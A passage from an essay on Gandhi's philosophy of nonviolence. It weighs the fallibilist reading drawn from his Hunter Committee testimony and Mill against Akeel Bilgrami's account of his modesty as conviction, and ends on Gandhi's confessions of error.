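The parable also leaves out reports that are entirely wrong. Every man in it touches the elephant, so every man is right about something. If a blind man touched the stable wall instead and concluded that elephants are made of brick, combining his report with the others would not make it true. Gandhi knew that he could make mistakes like this. When he decided in 1919 that he had misjudged how ready his followers were, he called it a blunder and did not claim that he had been right from his own point of view.

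## The fallibilist reading: no one may force on others a truth he might have wrong

Fallibilism starts from mistakes like that of the blind man at the stable wall, who is simply wrong and needs someone to tell him so. Many scholars think fallibilism explains Gandhi's nonviolence. On their reading, Gandhi thought he could not hurt an opponent because he himself might be wrong, but he could still argue with him, refuse to cooperate with him and go to prison to make him think again.

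### From partial truth to nonviolence

Gandhi never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from what he wrote and said between 1909 and 1926, it goes roughly like this:

1. No one has the whole truth, and what a person takes for truth may be mistaken.
2. My honest opponent may see something that I miss. I can't rule this out by looking harder at my own belief, because from the inside a mistake looks just like the truth.
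3. If I use violence and I am wrong, he pays for my error. If I kill him he can never correct me, and if I frighten him he will probably stop trying.
4. If I suffer instead, by going to jail or losing my property, the cost of my error falls on me. He is still free to answer, and I can still change my mind.
5. So if I have to act on a belief that might be wrong, I should press it through my own suffering and not through his.

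Step 1 has to include the possibility that a person's view is wrong as well as incomplete, because someone who thought his view was incomplete but accurate could use force for the part he saw without contradicting himself.

The clearest source for steps 3 and 4 is *Hind Swaraj* (1909), where Gandhi argues that if a person uses soul-force in an unjust cause, only that person suffers: "He does not make others suffer for his mistakes." Gandhi adds that people have often done things they later found to be wrong, and that no man can claim to be absolutely in the right. In his view, a thing is wrong for a man as long as that is his deliberate judgement, so he should refuse to do it and accept the consequences. Hazama found no use of the word *ahimsa* in this chapter, which is on satyagraha, so Gandhi was arguing from human error some six years before he began to call ahimsa the foundation of his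 method.

Gandhi applied the same idea to conscience in *Young India* in September 1926. He wrote that we will never all think alike and that we see truth in fragments and from different angles. He thought conscience was a good guide for one's own conduct, but that imposing that conduct on everyone would be an "insufferable interference" with their freedom of conscience.

The historian Sumit Sarkar writes in *Modern India* (1983) that Gandhi thought it sinful to enforce a partial understanding of the truth by violence, because nobody could be sure of having reached the ultimate truth. Sarkar also points out that nonviolence suited businessmen and better-off peasants, who had something to lose if the struggle against the British turned into a social revolution. That helps explain why the doctrine spread, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

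Raghavan Iyer, a political philosopher, treats truth and nonviolence as Gandhi's two basic principles in *The Moral and Political Thought of Mahatma Gandhi* (1973). In his reading, relative truth supports tolerance because a person who knows that his truth is relative has no standing to impose it. Joan Bondurant, an American political scientist, had gone further in *Conquest of Violence* (1958), where she treated satyagraha as a way of finding things out. Each side enters the conflict with its own view of the truth, and if the method works, they reach a solution that is new to both and that both can accept.

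Bondurant tested this against campaigns including the Ahmedabad textile strike of 1918, in which Gandhi led the mill workers (civilresistance.info, *Joan V. Bondurant*). The workers had hoped for a rise of about 50%, and the owners offered 20%. Gandhi and his colleagues looked into wages and persuaded the workers to ask for 35%, so he corrected his own side before confronting the owners. The settlement gave the workers 35% for one day, 20% for the next and 27.5% from then until an arbitrator decided the final figure, which was 35%.

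### Setalvad's question

Gandhi gave oral evidence to the Hunter Committee at Ahmedabad on 9 January 1920. The year before, he had led a campaign against the Rowlatt Acts, which allowed the government to imprison suspects without trial, and a committee of satyagrahis had chosen which laws its members would break. Lord Hunter, the chairman, asked how a governor should regard people who did this. Gandhi said that if he were governor he would welcome them and make them his advisers. Hunter observed that people differ about whether a law is just. Gandhi replied that this was the main reason he excluded violence, since a satyagrahi gives his opponent the same independence that he claims for himself.

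Sir Chimanlal Setalvad, a Bombay lawyer and one of the three Indian members, then asked who was to determine the truth. Gandhi said that each individual would determine it for himself. Setalvad asked whether individuals would then take different views, and whether this would lead to confusion. Gandhi did not think it would. Setalvad said that people who honestly strive after truth still arrive at different notions of it. Gandhi answered that this was why nonviolence was a "necessary corollary", and that without it there would be "confusion and worse".

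This is the best single piece of evidence for the fallibilist reading. Under questioning from a skilled lawyer, Gandhi defended nonviolence by pointing to honest disagreement, without appealing to scripture or the sanctity of life.

It is an incomplete reply to Setalvad, though. Nonviolence can keep honest disagreement from turning into bloodshed, but it can't settle who is right. Thousands of sincere people could still peacefully break thousands of different laws, which would be the kind of confusion that worries a government.

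In practice Gandhi left some decisions to a committee rather than to each individual. *Day-to-Day with Gandhi* (Desai, 1968), the diary of his secretary Mahadev Desai, includes a note that Gandhi sent to the press after police and soldiers fired on crowds in Delhi on 30 March 1919. The crowd was alleged, among other things, to have refused a magistrate's order to disperse. Gandhi wrote that refusing could be consistent with the satyagraha pledge but that, if the allegation was true, the crowd had acted too early, because the committee had not yet decided to disobey such orders.

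Setalvad noticed this side of the movement too. He asked whether a seeker of truth did not need high moral and intellectual equipment. Gandhi said it would be impossible to expect that of everyone. Setalvad concluded that people with less of it would have to follow someone else blindly. Gandhi rejected the word "blindly", but said that anyone who did not want to pursue truth independently needed to follow someone who had determined it.

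That answer is awkward for a fallibilist. If the leader may be mistaken, his followers need some way to notice, and Gandhi had just said they did not need the leader's equipment. Fallibilism works best when many people check one another for mistakes. If most members of a mass movement rely on one man's judgement, it has fewer such checks than one would expect from its size.

### The later of two writings

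In the 29 April 1933 issue of *Harijan*, the weekly he founded that year for his campaign against untouchability, Gandhi told readers how to deal with his changes of mind. He wrote that he did not care about appearing consistent and had discarded many ideas. In the same passage, he advised that a reader who found two of his writings in conflict, and still had faith in his sanity, "would do well to choose the later of the two".

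His views on caste show what the rule was for. In 1921 he wrote that the ban on marrying and dining across caste lines was essential to the soul's rapid evolution. By 1946 he allowed a couple to marry at his ashram only if one of them came from an "untouchable" caste. He had changed a moral belief, and someone who read only the 1921 article would think he held the opposite of his mature view.

The rule is a sensible guide to what Gandhi thought, but a less reliable guide to what is true, since people also change their minds for the worse. A thorough fallibilist would tell readers to judge each view by its reasons rather than its date. Gandhi seems to have assumed that a sincere seeker improves with time, which is close to his belief that anyone who honestly takes the wrong path will stumble and find his way back.

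He returned to the subject in *Harijan* in September 1939. He said that he aimed to be consistent with truth as it presented itself to him at a given moment, not with his previous statements, and that as a result he had grown "from truth to truth". He added that whenever he had been obliged to compare his latest writing with older work, even from fifty years before, he had found no inconsistency. He advised friends who did see one to look first for an underlying consistency, and then to take the later meaning unless they preferred the old one.

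The two statements are hard to reconcile. In 1933 Gandhi said he had discarded many ideas, but in 1939 he said he could find no inconsistency in half a century of writing. By his own rule, readers should prefer the later statement, which is less fallibilist. "From truth to truth" is an odd way to describe correcting mistakes, which would presumably mean going from error to truth. It suits a person whose earlier view was adequate to what he could see at the time. The fallibilist can point to what Gandhi did about caste, but has to admit that Gandhi did not always describe his changes of mind as corrections.

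### Mill's argument and Gandhi's

The best-known argument from fallibility to freedom is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argues that society should not silence an opinion even if it believes the opinion is false. The opinion may be true, and those who silence it then lose the chance to correct their error. Mill says that anyone who silences discussion assumes his own infallibility. The opinion may instead contain part of the truth, and since the prevailing view is rarely the whole truth, only debate between the two will supply the rest. Even if the opinion is entirely false, people who never have to defend the true view will hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget its grounds and meaning.

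Mill considers an objection that also applies to Gandhi. Governments and individuals have to act on their best judgement even though it may be wrong, so why may they not suppress an opinion on the same basis? He answers that we may presume an opinion true if everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has, but we may not assume it true in order to prevent refutation. Others' freedom to contradict us justifies us in acting on our beliefs. This makes sense of Gandhi's practice, since he could act firmly on relative truth as long as his opponents remained free and able to show that he was wrong.

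But Mill was defending the freedom to hold and express opinions, and he allowed society to use force to prevent harm to others. Gandhi applied the argument to the means of struggle, and held that doubt rules out violence even against a person who is doing an injustice.

Mill and Gandhi also disagreed about who was fit for this freedom. Gandhi gave the benefit of the doubt to the people who ruled him. Mill, who worked from 1823 until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India, wrote that his principle did not apply to peoples who were not yet capable of improvement through free and equal discussion. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. Since he argued from fallibility, he should have asked whether the rulers could be wrong about who the barbarians were.

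Mill relied on debate to expose error, but Gandhi thought debate often failed and that suffering could reach people whom argument had not. In *Gandhi's Legacy*, a lecture for the 125th anniversary of Gandhi's birth, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh explains that Gandhi valued rational discussion but saw that much of what passes for it is alternating monologue or public relations. A satyagrahi therefore began by seeking a dialogue. If the opponent refused, or only pretended to take part, the satyagrahi took his stand and accepted the punishment. He suspended the struggle as soon as the opponent was willing to talk in good faith.

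Mill was less hopeful than Gandhi about how such a struggle would end. He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and gave examples of persecutors who had succeeded. Gandhi believed that truth cannot be destroyed, because it is what exists, and this belief made it easier for him to recommend suffering. If Mill is right about the history, a satyagrahi may suffer for a true belief and lose, and the belief may disappear with him.

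### Persuasion and pressure

Farah Godrej (2006), in *Nonviolence and Gandhi's Truth*, turns the argument into a method for settling political disputes in societies whose citizens hold different religions and ideals. She argues that people who act on limited truths will sometimes act on mistaken ones, so they need nonviolence (ahimsa) as a safeguard. Practising ahimsa, she says, also trains people in self-examination, which helps them choose between limited truths.

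Godrej takes three things from Gandhi that a citizen could adopt without sharing his religion: recognising that one may be wrong, examining and revising one's opinions, and being willing to suffer for them nonviolently. In a formal dispute, each side would engage with the merits and moral content of the other's case. Those who remained unconvinced would have to be ready to accept punishment for their position. How much suffering is appropriate depends on the issue. Godrej would not expect a person to face beatings or death over restrictions on certain books, but she would expect much more of someone resisting slavery.

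Godrej contrasts this with the approach of the American philosopher John Rawls, who looked for political principles that citizens could share despite their disagreements about the good life. Rawls did not make truth the aim of political philosophy. She thinks that this leaves out questions on which people's deepest moral claims conflict, and that Gandhi's method lets ordinary people raise those questions through action. Rawls feared that moral certainty would lead to oppression, but she thinks self-scrutiny and nonviolence greatly reduce that danger.

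"Arbitration" is rather too strong a word for this, however, because an arbitrator ends a dispute by choosing an answer. Two groups could both examine themselves honestly and go to jail, and still disagree. Godrej's method is valuable because it would keep the dispute open and prevent either group from crushing the other, but someone would still have to decide what the law would be in the meantime.

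Her method also works only if suffering persuades people rather than coerces them. Parekh explains why Gandhi cared about the difference. Each person has a particular nature and sees the world from a particular place, and if others make him act against a sincere belief, they violate his truth and make him untrue to himself. They have a duty to argue with him, but if he is still unconvinced, they should leave him alone. Gandhi allowed compulsion only when a person's conduct had grave social consequences and nothing else would deter him, and even then regarded it as a regrettable necessity.

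Gandhi tried to hold his own supporters to this distinction. After the Delhi shootings, members of the crowd were also accused of trying to make sweet-sellers at the railway station close their stalls and of keeping people from boarding trams. Gandhi accepted a local leader's account, which seemed to deny this, but wrote that such conduct would break the pledge. He said no one could put pressure on people who did not accept the movement's advice.

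Gandhi found it harder to keep pressure out of his own actions. When the Ahmedabad strikers began to waver in 1918, he announced that he would fast until they either reached a settlement or left the mills altogether. The mill owners settled after three days. He meant the fast to strengthen the workers, but he admitted in the Autobiography that it had a grave defect, because he was a close friend of the owners and it was bound to affect their decision. An owner could give in to keep a friend from starving without being persuaded that the workers were right about wages.

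*Duragraha* is stubborn resistance that aims more to harass an opponent than to enlighten him. The Satyagraha Foundation's *Satyagraha Versus Duragraha* compares it with satyagraha by how each uses pressure and persuasion, and describes fasts, strikes and civil disobedience as partial expressions of satyagraha rather than its essence. This corrects step 4. A fast or a strike leaves the opponent's mind free only if he can refuse without facing ruin or disgrace.

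### Why should doubt favour nonviolence?

There is a gap between steps 2 and 5. If any belief might be wrong, so might the belief that violence is wrong. A fallibilist should be as ready to doubt nonviolence as his views on the salt tax, and doubt alone doesn't seem to favour nonviolence over violence. A person who refrains from force because he might be mistaken may also leave the other side's mistake in place, and other people may suffer for it.

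The Satyagraha Foundation's *Truth And Nonviolence* says people can pursue truth without being nonviolent, and nonviolence without pursuing truth. It adds that Gandhi, though he opposed war, thought one side in a war could have the more just cause and deserve a nonviolent person's moral support. So he did not think human ignorance made all causes equally just. If he could judge that one army was in the right, someone may fairly ask why he could not sometimes judge that it should fight.

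The usual reply is that violence does irreversible harm. Gandhi wrote in 1925 that when violence appears to do good, the good is "only temporary", while the evil it does is permanent. A government that jails a man by mistake can release him, even though it cannot give him back the years, but it cannot undo a mistaken hanging. Someone who expects to make mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer ones he can correct.

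A simple calculation, which is not Gandhi's own, shows how strong this reason is. Let *p* be the probability that my cause is right. Let *B* be the extra good that violence would achieve over nonviolent means if I am right, and let *H* be the harm it would do if I am wrong. Violence then has the better expected result only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). I need to be more than 50% sure if the harm equals the good, and more than 90% sure if the harm is nine times the good. Killing makes *H* large, and people in the middle of a political quarrel tend to overestimate *p*, so a fallibilist should be very reluctant to kill.

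But this is a strong presumption against force, not an absolute ban. However large *H* is, some level of confidence will be high enough to justify it. Waiting can also be irreversible, and then *B* is large too. Gandhi accepted such a case in *Young India* in November 1926. He wrote that if a man runs amok with a sword, killing everyone he meets, and nobody dares to capture him alive, anyone who kills him will earn the community's gratitude. There is hardly any doubt about what the man is doing, and another person may die with each minute of delay.

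The reply also doesn't rule out everything Gandhi opposed. It is strongest against killing and maiming, but he opposed sabotage too, and an empty building can be rebuilt. He needed a further reason to rule out sabotage. On Parekh's account, forcing a person against his sincere belief violates his integrity even when the belief is false. That reason isn't fallibilist, because it would apply even if the person using force knew for certain that he was right.

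Self-suffering also doesn't always confine the harm to the person who made the mistake. It may when one man refuses to pay a tax, but when a leader calls out thousands of people, they and their families suffer most of the harm. After the Delhi shootings, Gandhi wrote to his friend Charles Andrews that he had been sad beyond measure for 24 hours and was now equally happy, because there could be no redemption without sacrifice. He had been travelling in southern India when the soldiers fired, and other people had died. If he had misjudged the campaign, they had suffered for his error, just as an opponent would have suffered if he had used violence. They had at least chosen to take part, if they understood the risk.

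Bondurant's reading suggests a different way to fill the gap. She treats nonviolence as a condition for testing beliefs, much as Mill treats free discussion. People who are trying to find out who is right have to keep one another alive and able to answer, whatever they come to believe. This explains why nonviolence would have a special place among a fallibilist's beliefs, but it does not put nonviolence beyond doubt, because whether nonviolence keeps an inquiry going depends on the opponent. A regime that kills its critics and hides the bodies learns nothing from their suffering. Bondurant granted that if Gandhi's philosophy contains a dogma, it is that refusing to do harm is the test of truth.

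Gandhi's attitude was not very experimental on this point. He wrote in 1936 that truth and nonviolence were "as old as the hills", and that all he had done was experiment with both on as large a scale as he could, sometimes making mistakes. He expected to find mistakes in how he applied the principle, but he seems rarely, if ever, to have said what result would have led him to give it up.

The fallibilist reading also faces a psychological difficulty. Harcourt, in *Introduction to Satyagraha*, stresses Gandhi's view that only someone entirely committed to the truth of his cause will have the strength to remain nonviolent. On this account, faith stops the reformer from lashing out and prepares him to sacrifice himself. A fallibilist can answer that people often risk their own lives on beliefs they know to be uncertain, as explorers and test pilots do. But Gandhi still asks for more conviction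 than the argument from doubt can justify, and the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami denies that Gandhi's modesty rested on doubt.

Both attitudes appear in a letter that Gandhi wrote to the poet Rabindranath Tagore on 5 April 1919, which Desai copied into his diary. Gandhi asked for Tagore's considered opinion of the Rowlatt campaign and urged him to say so if he had changed his mind. He wrote that he valued even adverse opinions from friends because they served as "light-houses" that warned him of danger, though they might not make him change his course. Such warnings could help him avoid dangers along the way, but they couldn't show him that his goal was wrong. In the same letter he said he had an "unwavering belief" that the forces against him were all supporting untruth.

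## The conviction reading: Akeel Bilgrami's case that Gandhi's modesty did not rest on doubt

Akeel Bilgrami, an Indian-born philosopher at Columbia University, also used to read Gandhi as a fallibilist who rejected violence because nobody can be sure of having the truth. For years he thought this reading more or less uncontroversial. After going back to Gandhi's writings, especially his articles in *Young India*, he decided that it was a "spectacular misreading". In *Gandhi, the Philosopher*, Bilgrami argues that Gandhi was modest about his moral opinions but held them with full conviction. Gandhi did not think this conviction entitled him to criticise people who disagreed.

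Bilgrami grants that some of Gandhi's remarks sound fallibilist, but sets them aside because he thinks they don't fit the rest of what Gandhi believed. He uses Gandhi's "integrity" to mean that Gandhi's political tactics followed from his most abstract views about knowledge and morals, so a reader can use the whole to interpret the parts. Bilgrami says that the ambition and originality of the resulting philosophy interest him far more than its plausibility, and he doesn't claim that it is true.

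### A message in a bottle

Bilgrami quotes Sumit Sarkar's fallibilist summary of Gandhi and says it attributes Mill's argument to Gandhi. He thinks the argument is poor and that Gandhi would have found it alien.

One of Bilgrami's complaints is that it makes little sense to seek something we know we can never attain. A defender of Mill may answer that we can attain the truth but can't know when we have done so. Bilgrami thinks this hardly helps, because such a search could succeed only by a fluke, like sending a message in a bottle out to sea.

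The comparison seems too harsh. A detective who has cleared four of five suspects has made progress, even if the fifth never confesses and some doubt always remains. Gandhi also described a search much like the one Bilgrami finds senseless. In his prison letters of 1930, he wrote that nobody can realise perfect Truth while living in a mortal body, but that we must not give up the quest. He did think the quest could end, because a person who gave up all attachment would become free of the body and realise God as Truth.

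Bilgrami also finds a tension in Mill's premises. Mill starts from the fact that many past opinions have turned out to be wrong, and infers that our present ones might be wrong too. But we judge past opinions by our present ones. For example, because we trust modern medicine, we say that doctors were wrong to bleed patients for fevers. If Mill persuades us to trust modern medicine less, we should also be less sure that bleeding was a mistake, and his argument loses some of its evidence.

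Mill could repair this argument. Doctors who believe that bleeding cures a fever and doctors who believe that it doesn't can't both be right. We therefore know that many confident people have been wrong, even without deciding which group it was. So the history of disagreement gives us a reason for modesty even if we don't assume that present opinion is correct.

Bilgrami's claim that a general lack of conviction is foreign to Gandhi is better supported. Gandhi's *What is Satyagraha?*, a collection of short extracts, includes a passage from October 1927 about a satyagrahi who has tried every petition and appeal and then hears the call of the inner voice. Once he begins, "he has burnt his boats and there is no receding". The language is strong, given that Gandhi had himself suspended a national campaign in 1919. In *Truth and Truths*, Joardar similarly doubts that Gandhi's "experiments" tested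 a hypothesis, because Gandhi was certain from the beginning of the Truth he was experimenting with, which was God. But someone can be certain of God and still be unsure whether to start a particular strike.

### Judging without criticising

Bilgrami traces Gandhi's modesty to his idea of moral judgement. In Bilgrami's account, a satyagrahi must refrain from physical violence and must also not feel hostile to the people he resists or criticise them, even in thought. He may refuse to follow them, and he may disobey them and go to prison for it. Bilgrami says a person can resist with a pure heart, whereas criticism comes from an impure one and easily turns into hostility and then violence.

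Some of Gandhi's colleagues gave similar advice for a more practical reason. They thought criticising the British would only make them defensive, so it was better to resist without criticism. Gandhi occasionally said similar things himself, but Bilgrami thinks he wanted more. People who refrained from criticism only because it didn't work were still treating nonviolence as a tool.

Bilgrami explains what Gandhi was rejecting with a term from moral philosophy, universalisability. If I judge an act right for me, I must judge it right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Suppose that a lawyer in Bombay decides to stop working in the British courts on moral grounds. If his judgement is universalisable, he is committed to the following:

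1. In my circumstances, I ought to give up my practice.
2. So anyone in relevantly similar circumstances ought to give up his.
3. My colleague is in similar circumstances and is still practising.
4. So my colleague is doing wrong.

Choosing a flavour of ice cream is different. A man who chooses vanilla doesn't have to believe that people who choose chocolate have made a mistake.

Universalisability is weaker than universality. A universal value applies to everyone, whether or not they hold it. Universalisability concerns only what someone who holds a value must think about other people. Step 2 would still follow from step 1 even if the lawyer were wrong about the courts. But by step 4 he is criticising his colleague, and Bilgrami thinks Gandhi saw the beginnings of violence in that criticism. On his reading, Gandhi accepted step 1 with complete conviction and denied that it led to step 2.

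This makes it hard to see how giving up the courts differs from choosing vanilla. Gandhi didn't regard his moral choices as private tastes, and Bilgrami thinks conditions in India gave him a practical reason to want them to matter to others. A religious bigot in effect tells someone of another faith, "You must be my brother", while a high-caste Hindu tells a person of lower caste that he never will be. Bilgrami prefers even the bigot's attitude, because the bigot cares enough about what he takes for truth to want to share it. He thinks Gandhi wanted to keep this concern for others without the force.

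### Examples in place of principles

Bilgrami's solution is that a satyagrahi sets an example. Moral philosophers have a saying that when one chooses for oneself, one chooses for everyone, and they usually mean that a moral choice lays down a principle others must follow. Bilgrami finds a different version implied in Gandhi's writings, that when one chooses for oneself, "one sets an example to everyone".

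Bilgrami illustrates the difference with a story about two Oxford philosophers. J. L. Austin, tired of hearing Richard Hare explain that moral choices reveal principles, asked him what he would say to a student who offered him five pounds for a top mark. Hare said he would tell the student that he did not take bribes, on principle. Austin replied that he thought he would just say "No thanks". Both men would refuse the money, but only Hare thought his refusal needed a principle.

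If other people don't follow an example, the person who set it may be disappointed, partly in himself for not setting it well enough. But they have not disobeyed him or broken a rule, so Bilgrami thinks the person who set the example has no basis for calling them wrong. He considers disappointment a different attitude from contempt, and less likely to lead to violence. This lets Gandhi be fully confident in his values and still modest towards other people.

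Bilgrami admits the idea puzzles him. When he was twelve, he and his father came across a wallet on a path by a beach, with rupees sticking out of it. His father asked why they should not take it. Bilgrami said they should take it, because otherwise somebody else would. His father answered, "If we don't take it, nobody else will." Nobody saw them leave it, so it is hard to see how they could have set an example. Bilgrami finds the thought romantic, as if goodness were "a sort of mysterious contagion".

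Bilgrami concludes that examples work best where people can see one another, as in a family or a small village. He thinks this is part of why Gandhi disliked people moving to large cities, and why Gandhi fasted where many people could see him.

Gandhi also wrote about a case like the lost wallet. In his prison letter on non-stealing, he told the ashram that taking something in the belief that it belongs to nobody is theft, and that things found on the roadside belong to the ruler or the local authority. Members had to hand anything they found near the ashram to the secretary, who would pass it on to the police if it was not ashram property. This is a rule, and it applies whether or not anyone is watching. Bilgrami could reply that the members had chosen to live by the ashram's vows, but Gandhi did not limit his claim about theft to members.

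### Truth as moral experience

Gandhi named his method after truth, which is surprising if his modesty came from the way he held his values. Bilgrami answers that truth was a moral notion for Gandhi. We usually treat truth as a property of sentences, which Bilgrami calls the cognitive notion of truth. For example, "The mill pays its weavers less than it did last year" is true if the mill does pay them less. On his reading, Gandhi thought truth was a property of a person's own moral experience, not of sentences describing the world.

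Bilgrami connects this to Gandhi's hostility to modern technology. If truth belongs to descriptions of the world, people can collect truths, build on them and use them to control things. They begin to see nature as something outside their moral lives, to be studied and then conquered. Bilgrami thinks Gandhi wanted to prevent this by denying that truth belongs to descriptions of the world. He interprets Gandhi's daily cotton spinning as a symbol of a more practical relation to the world.

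Gandhi's prison letter on Truth supports Bilgrami only in part. Gandhi said that the test of Truth shows us what is worth doing, seeing and reading, which are questions of value. But he also wrote that where there is no Truth there can be no true knowledge, and that a person who had realised Truth fully would have nothing left to know. He seems to have wanted one word for both goodness and knowledge, not to remove knowledge from the idea of truth.

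Bilgrami says the texts do not settle whether Gandhi rejected cognitive truth altogether or only denied that it had any value of its own. He adopts the milder interpretation because it is more sympathetic to Gandhi, but then argues that even this view is wrong.

His objection begins with liars, who show that valuing truth can't be the same as valuing truthfulness. A merchant who lies about the weight of a bale of cotton has to know or believe something about its real weight. He takes the trouble to hide the truth because he cares about it. He doesn't value telling the truth, which is a moral fault, but he still values having it.

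On Bilgrami's account, even liars value truth in this sense, but bullshitters do not, because they talk or write without caring whether they are right. His example is the hoax in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to publish a nonsensical article. Most commentators blamed the journal's relativism. Bilgrami suspects that the editors would have been just as happy to print a nonsensical attack on relativism, provided it used the right jargon. If he is right, the editors failed to value truth even if they told no lies.

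He concludes that Gandhi should have accepted that getting things right has value. Gandhi's own effort to work out how truth, nonviolence and politics fit together depended on it, as did some of his practical work. In his inquiry into wages at Ahmedabad, for example, he could not have worked out a reasonable rise through sincerity alone.

Bilgrami thinks a religious pessimism about human nature led Gandhi into error. Gandhi believed that criticism would eventually turn into violence, and that valuing scientific truth would lead to the conquest of nature. Most modern people think that laws and good politics can prevent both. Bilgrami leaves open whether they are right.

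Bilgrami gave a rather different impression of Gandhi in a January 2026 lecture. *Value, Autonomy, The Social and The Natural* (2026) describes *Hind Swaraj* as teaching that Indians would not be free just because the British had left, and that they also had to acquire the truth about society, politics and political economy. Truth about political economy sounds much more cognitive than truth as moral experience.

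### Did Gandhi give up criticism?

Bilgrami quotes the "Ashram Vows" section of Gandhi's book *Hindu Dharma* to show that Gandhi opposed criticism. In the quoted passage, Gandhi says that hatred, ill will and "making negative criticisms of others" violate ahimsa. The passage is very close to Gandhi's prison letter "Ahimsa or Love", and the section contains a chapter with that title. But the letter as published in *From Yeravda Mandir* does not mention criticism. Gandhi wrote the letters in Gujarati and revised this English translation himself. Another version may have the extra words, but they are weak evidence for the claim that he removed criticism from morals.

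Elsewhere Gandhi criticised freely. In 1920 he said that he could combine the greatest love with the greatest "opposition to wrong", and he described political struggle as mostly opposing error in the form of unjust laws. A satyagrahi was to begin by petitioning the lawgiver to make him see the error. In 1925 Gandhi wrote that he contemplated a mental, and therefore moral, opposition to immoralities. Opposing an immorality mentally seems to require a critical thought about it.

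A passage from the Autobiography, reprinted by the study guide Shmoop, suggests a simpler account. Gandhi writes that "man and his deed are two distinct things". He says a wicked deed deserves disapproval, but the person who did it always deserves respect or pity. The Bombay lawyer could then reach step 4 and conclude that his colleague was doing wrong, as long as he didn't hate him for it. In the letter on ahimsa, Gandhi treated thieves this way. He called them brethren and said it was better to endure them than to punish them, but he also expected them to give up their "evil ways" in the end.

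This account preserves much of what Bilgrami values in Gandhi. It explains how Gandhi could be sure that other people were wrong and still refuse to hurt or despise them, and it doesn't require him to give up universalisability. A person might still find it hard to condemn an act without coming to dislike the person who did it. Gandhi himself said that people understood the precept of hating the sin and not the sinner but rarely practised it.

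Bilgrami is also wrong that there is "no echo" in Gandhi of the fallibilist idea. In both the 1921 definition and the 1930 story of the ancient seeker, Gandhi based nonviolence on human ignorance of absolute Truth. Bilgrami can only set such passages aside by appealing to the unity of Gandhi's thought, and scholars disagree about how unified it was. A review in positions politics reports that Dwivedi and Mohan, who wrote a recent philosophical study, share Bilgrami's sense of Gandhi's "integrity", while Anthony Parel denies that Gandhi was a system builder. If Parel is right, Gandhi may have had more than one reason for being nonviolent.

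### Bad examples and confident bullies

People can also set bad examples. Raghuramaraju (2012), in *Forgotten Moral Exemplars of the West*, shares Bilgrami's preference for exemplary lives over moral principles, but asks how Bilgrami would deal with wrong acts that others come to imitate. An assassin who dies bravely may inspire more young men than a patient organiser. Gandhi knew this when he spoke against assassination to the Calcutta students in 1915. To tell them not to copy the assassin, he needed some standard other than the power of the example. Bilgrami could say that conscience supplies this standard, but the assassin may be following his conscience too.

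Raghuramaraju adds that the life of Christ has done much to shape Western moral theory, so the West already had an exemplar. Bilgrami credits Gandhi with seeing that examples could replace principles, and with separating Christian humility from the universal rules of Immanuel Kant, whose ethics many people regard as the philosophical form of Christianity. He does not claim that Gandhi invented the idea of the moral exemplar. Raghuramaraju also objects that Gandhi, unlike several other modern Indian thinkers, largely avoided offering Indian solutions to Western problems. This is a fair warning against treating Gandhi as a participant in an argument with Mill and Kant, but it has less force against Bilgrami's discussion of caste and religious hatred, which were problems Gandhi faced in India.

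Defenders of the conviction reading also need to explain why Gandhi's certainty did not make him a bully. The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta raises this problem in The Immanent Frame's *Truth and fraternity?*, a response to a different Bilgrami essay, on secularism. In that essay, Bilgrami suggested that a person who insists on his own truth and wants his bitter opponent to share it is treating the opponent as a brother. Mehta points out that dogmatists and narcissists also want everyone to agree with them, and they often feel entitled to dominate people who don't.

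Mehta thinks Gandhi avoided this because he put something of himself at stake. He fasted, gave up foods he loved, accepted imprisonment and was very patient. His opponents could see that a merely dogmatic man would not behave like this, and some reconsidered their views. Mehta accepts Bilgrami's point that Gandhi made himself an example, but he thinks Gandhi's sacrifice and patience made the example humane, and that conviction alone would not have been enough.

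### Mistakes of fact

Gandhi's admissions of error are the biggest problem for Bilgrami's claim about truth. When Gandhi said in 1919 that he had misjudged how ready his followers were, he was admitting that he had held a false belief. The cognitive notion of truth applies to sentences like "The people are ready." If Gandhi had valued only truthfulness, he would have had little to confess, because he had not lied. His comparison of himself with a careful scientist is also odd for someone who wanted to reject the scientific idea of truth. Bilgrami could reply that a public confession is itself a moral act and sets an example. I agree, but Gandhi also had to care whether his beliefs were accurate to think that a mistaken one needed confessing.

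A defender of the conviction reading would do better to drop the claim that truth is only moral experience. Gandhi could then be certain that violence was wrong and that a particular law was unjust, but much less certain whether a crowd would stay peaceful. Bilgrami's 2026 lecture helps describe such a person, although he is not discussing Gandhi's confessions there. He says that error, unlike truth, calls for an explanation. We can assume we see things as they are until something goes wrong, and then we have to ask which prejudice or illusion misled us. We have no rule for determining beforehand whether we are reasoning well or only seem to be, so all we can do is question our starting point again. Someone like this acts without hesitation but takes his mistakes seriously when he finds them.

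With that change, Bilgrami explains some things better than the fallibilists do. Gandhi asked his followers to give up hatred as well as violence, and doubt doesn't require that, since a man can suspect that he is wrong and still despise the people who disagree with him. Bilgrami can also explain why Gandhi never treated nonviolence as a rule of caution, to be dropped once he was sure enough of his cause. The fallibilists better explain the 1921 definition and what Gandhi told the Hunter Committee about honest disagreement. They also better explain his change of mind about marriage between castes, because there he gave up a moral conviction, which is more than admitting he had misjudged a crowd.

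## The confessions of 1919 and 1922

Gandhi's habit of confessing began long before he entered politics. In an early chapter of the Autobiography, he recounts that when he was about fifteen, he clipped a piece from his elder brother's solid gold armlet to pay off the brother's debt of some 25 rupees. He soon could not bear what he had done, but he did not dare to speak to his father because he feared the pain he would cause, not a beating. So he wrote a confession on a slip of paper and, trembling, handed it to his father, who was ill in bed. In it he admitted the theft, asked for a proper punishment, begged his father not to punish himself for his son's offence, and promised never to steal again.

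Gandhi's father sat up to read the confession, wept until the paper was wet, tore it up and lay down again. Gandhi had expected anger. He later called the scene a lesson in ahimsa. He concluded that the purest repentance is a clean confession, with a promise not to repeat the sin, made to someone who has the right to receive it.

The note and his later conduct as a politician together suggest six parts of a full confession, though the list is not Gandhi's own:

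1. Name the error exactly.
2. Own one's share of it.
3. Stop doing the thing.
4. Repair the harm.
5. Accept a penalty.
6. Say what will change.

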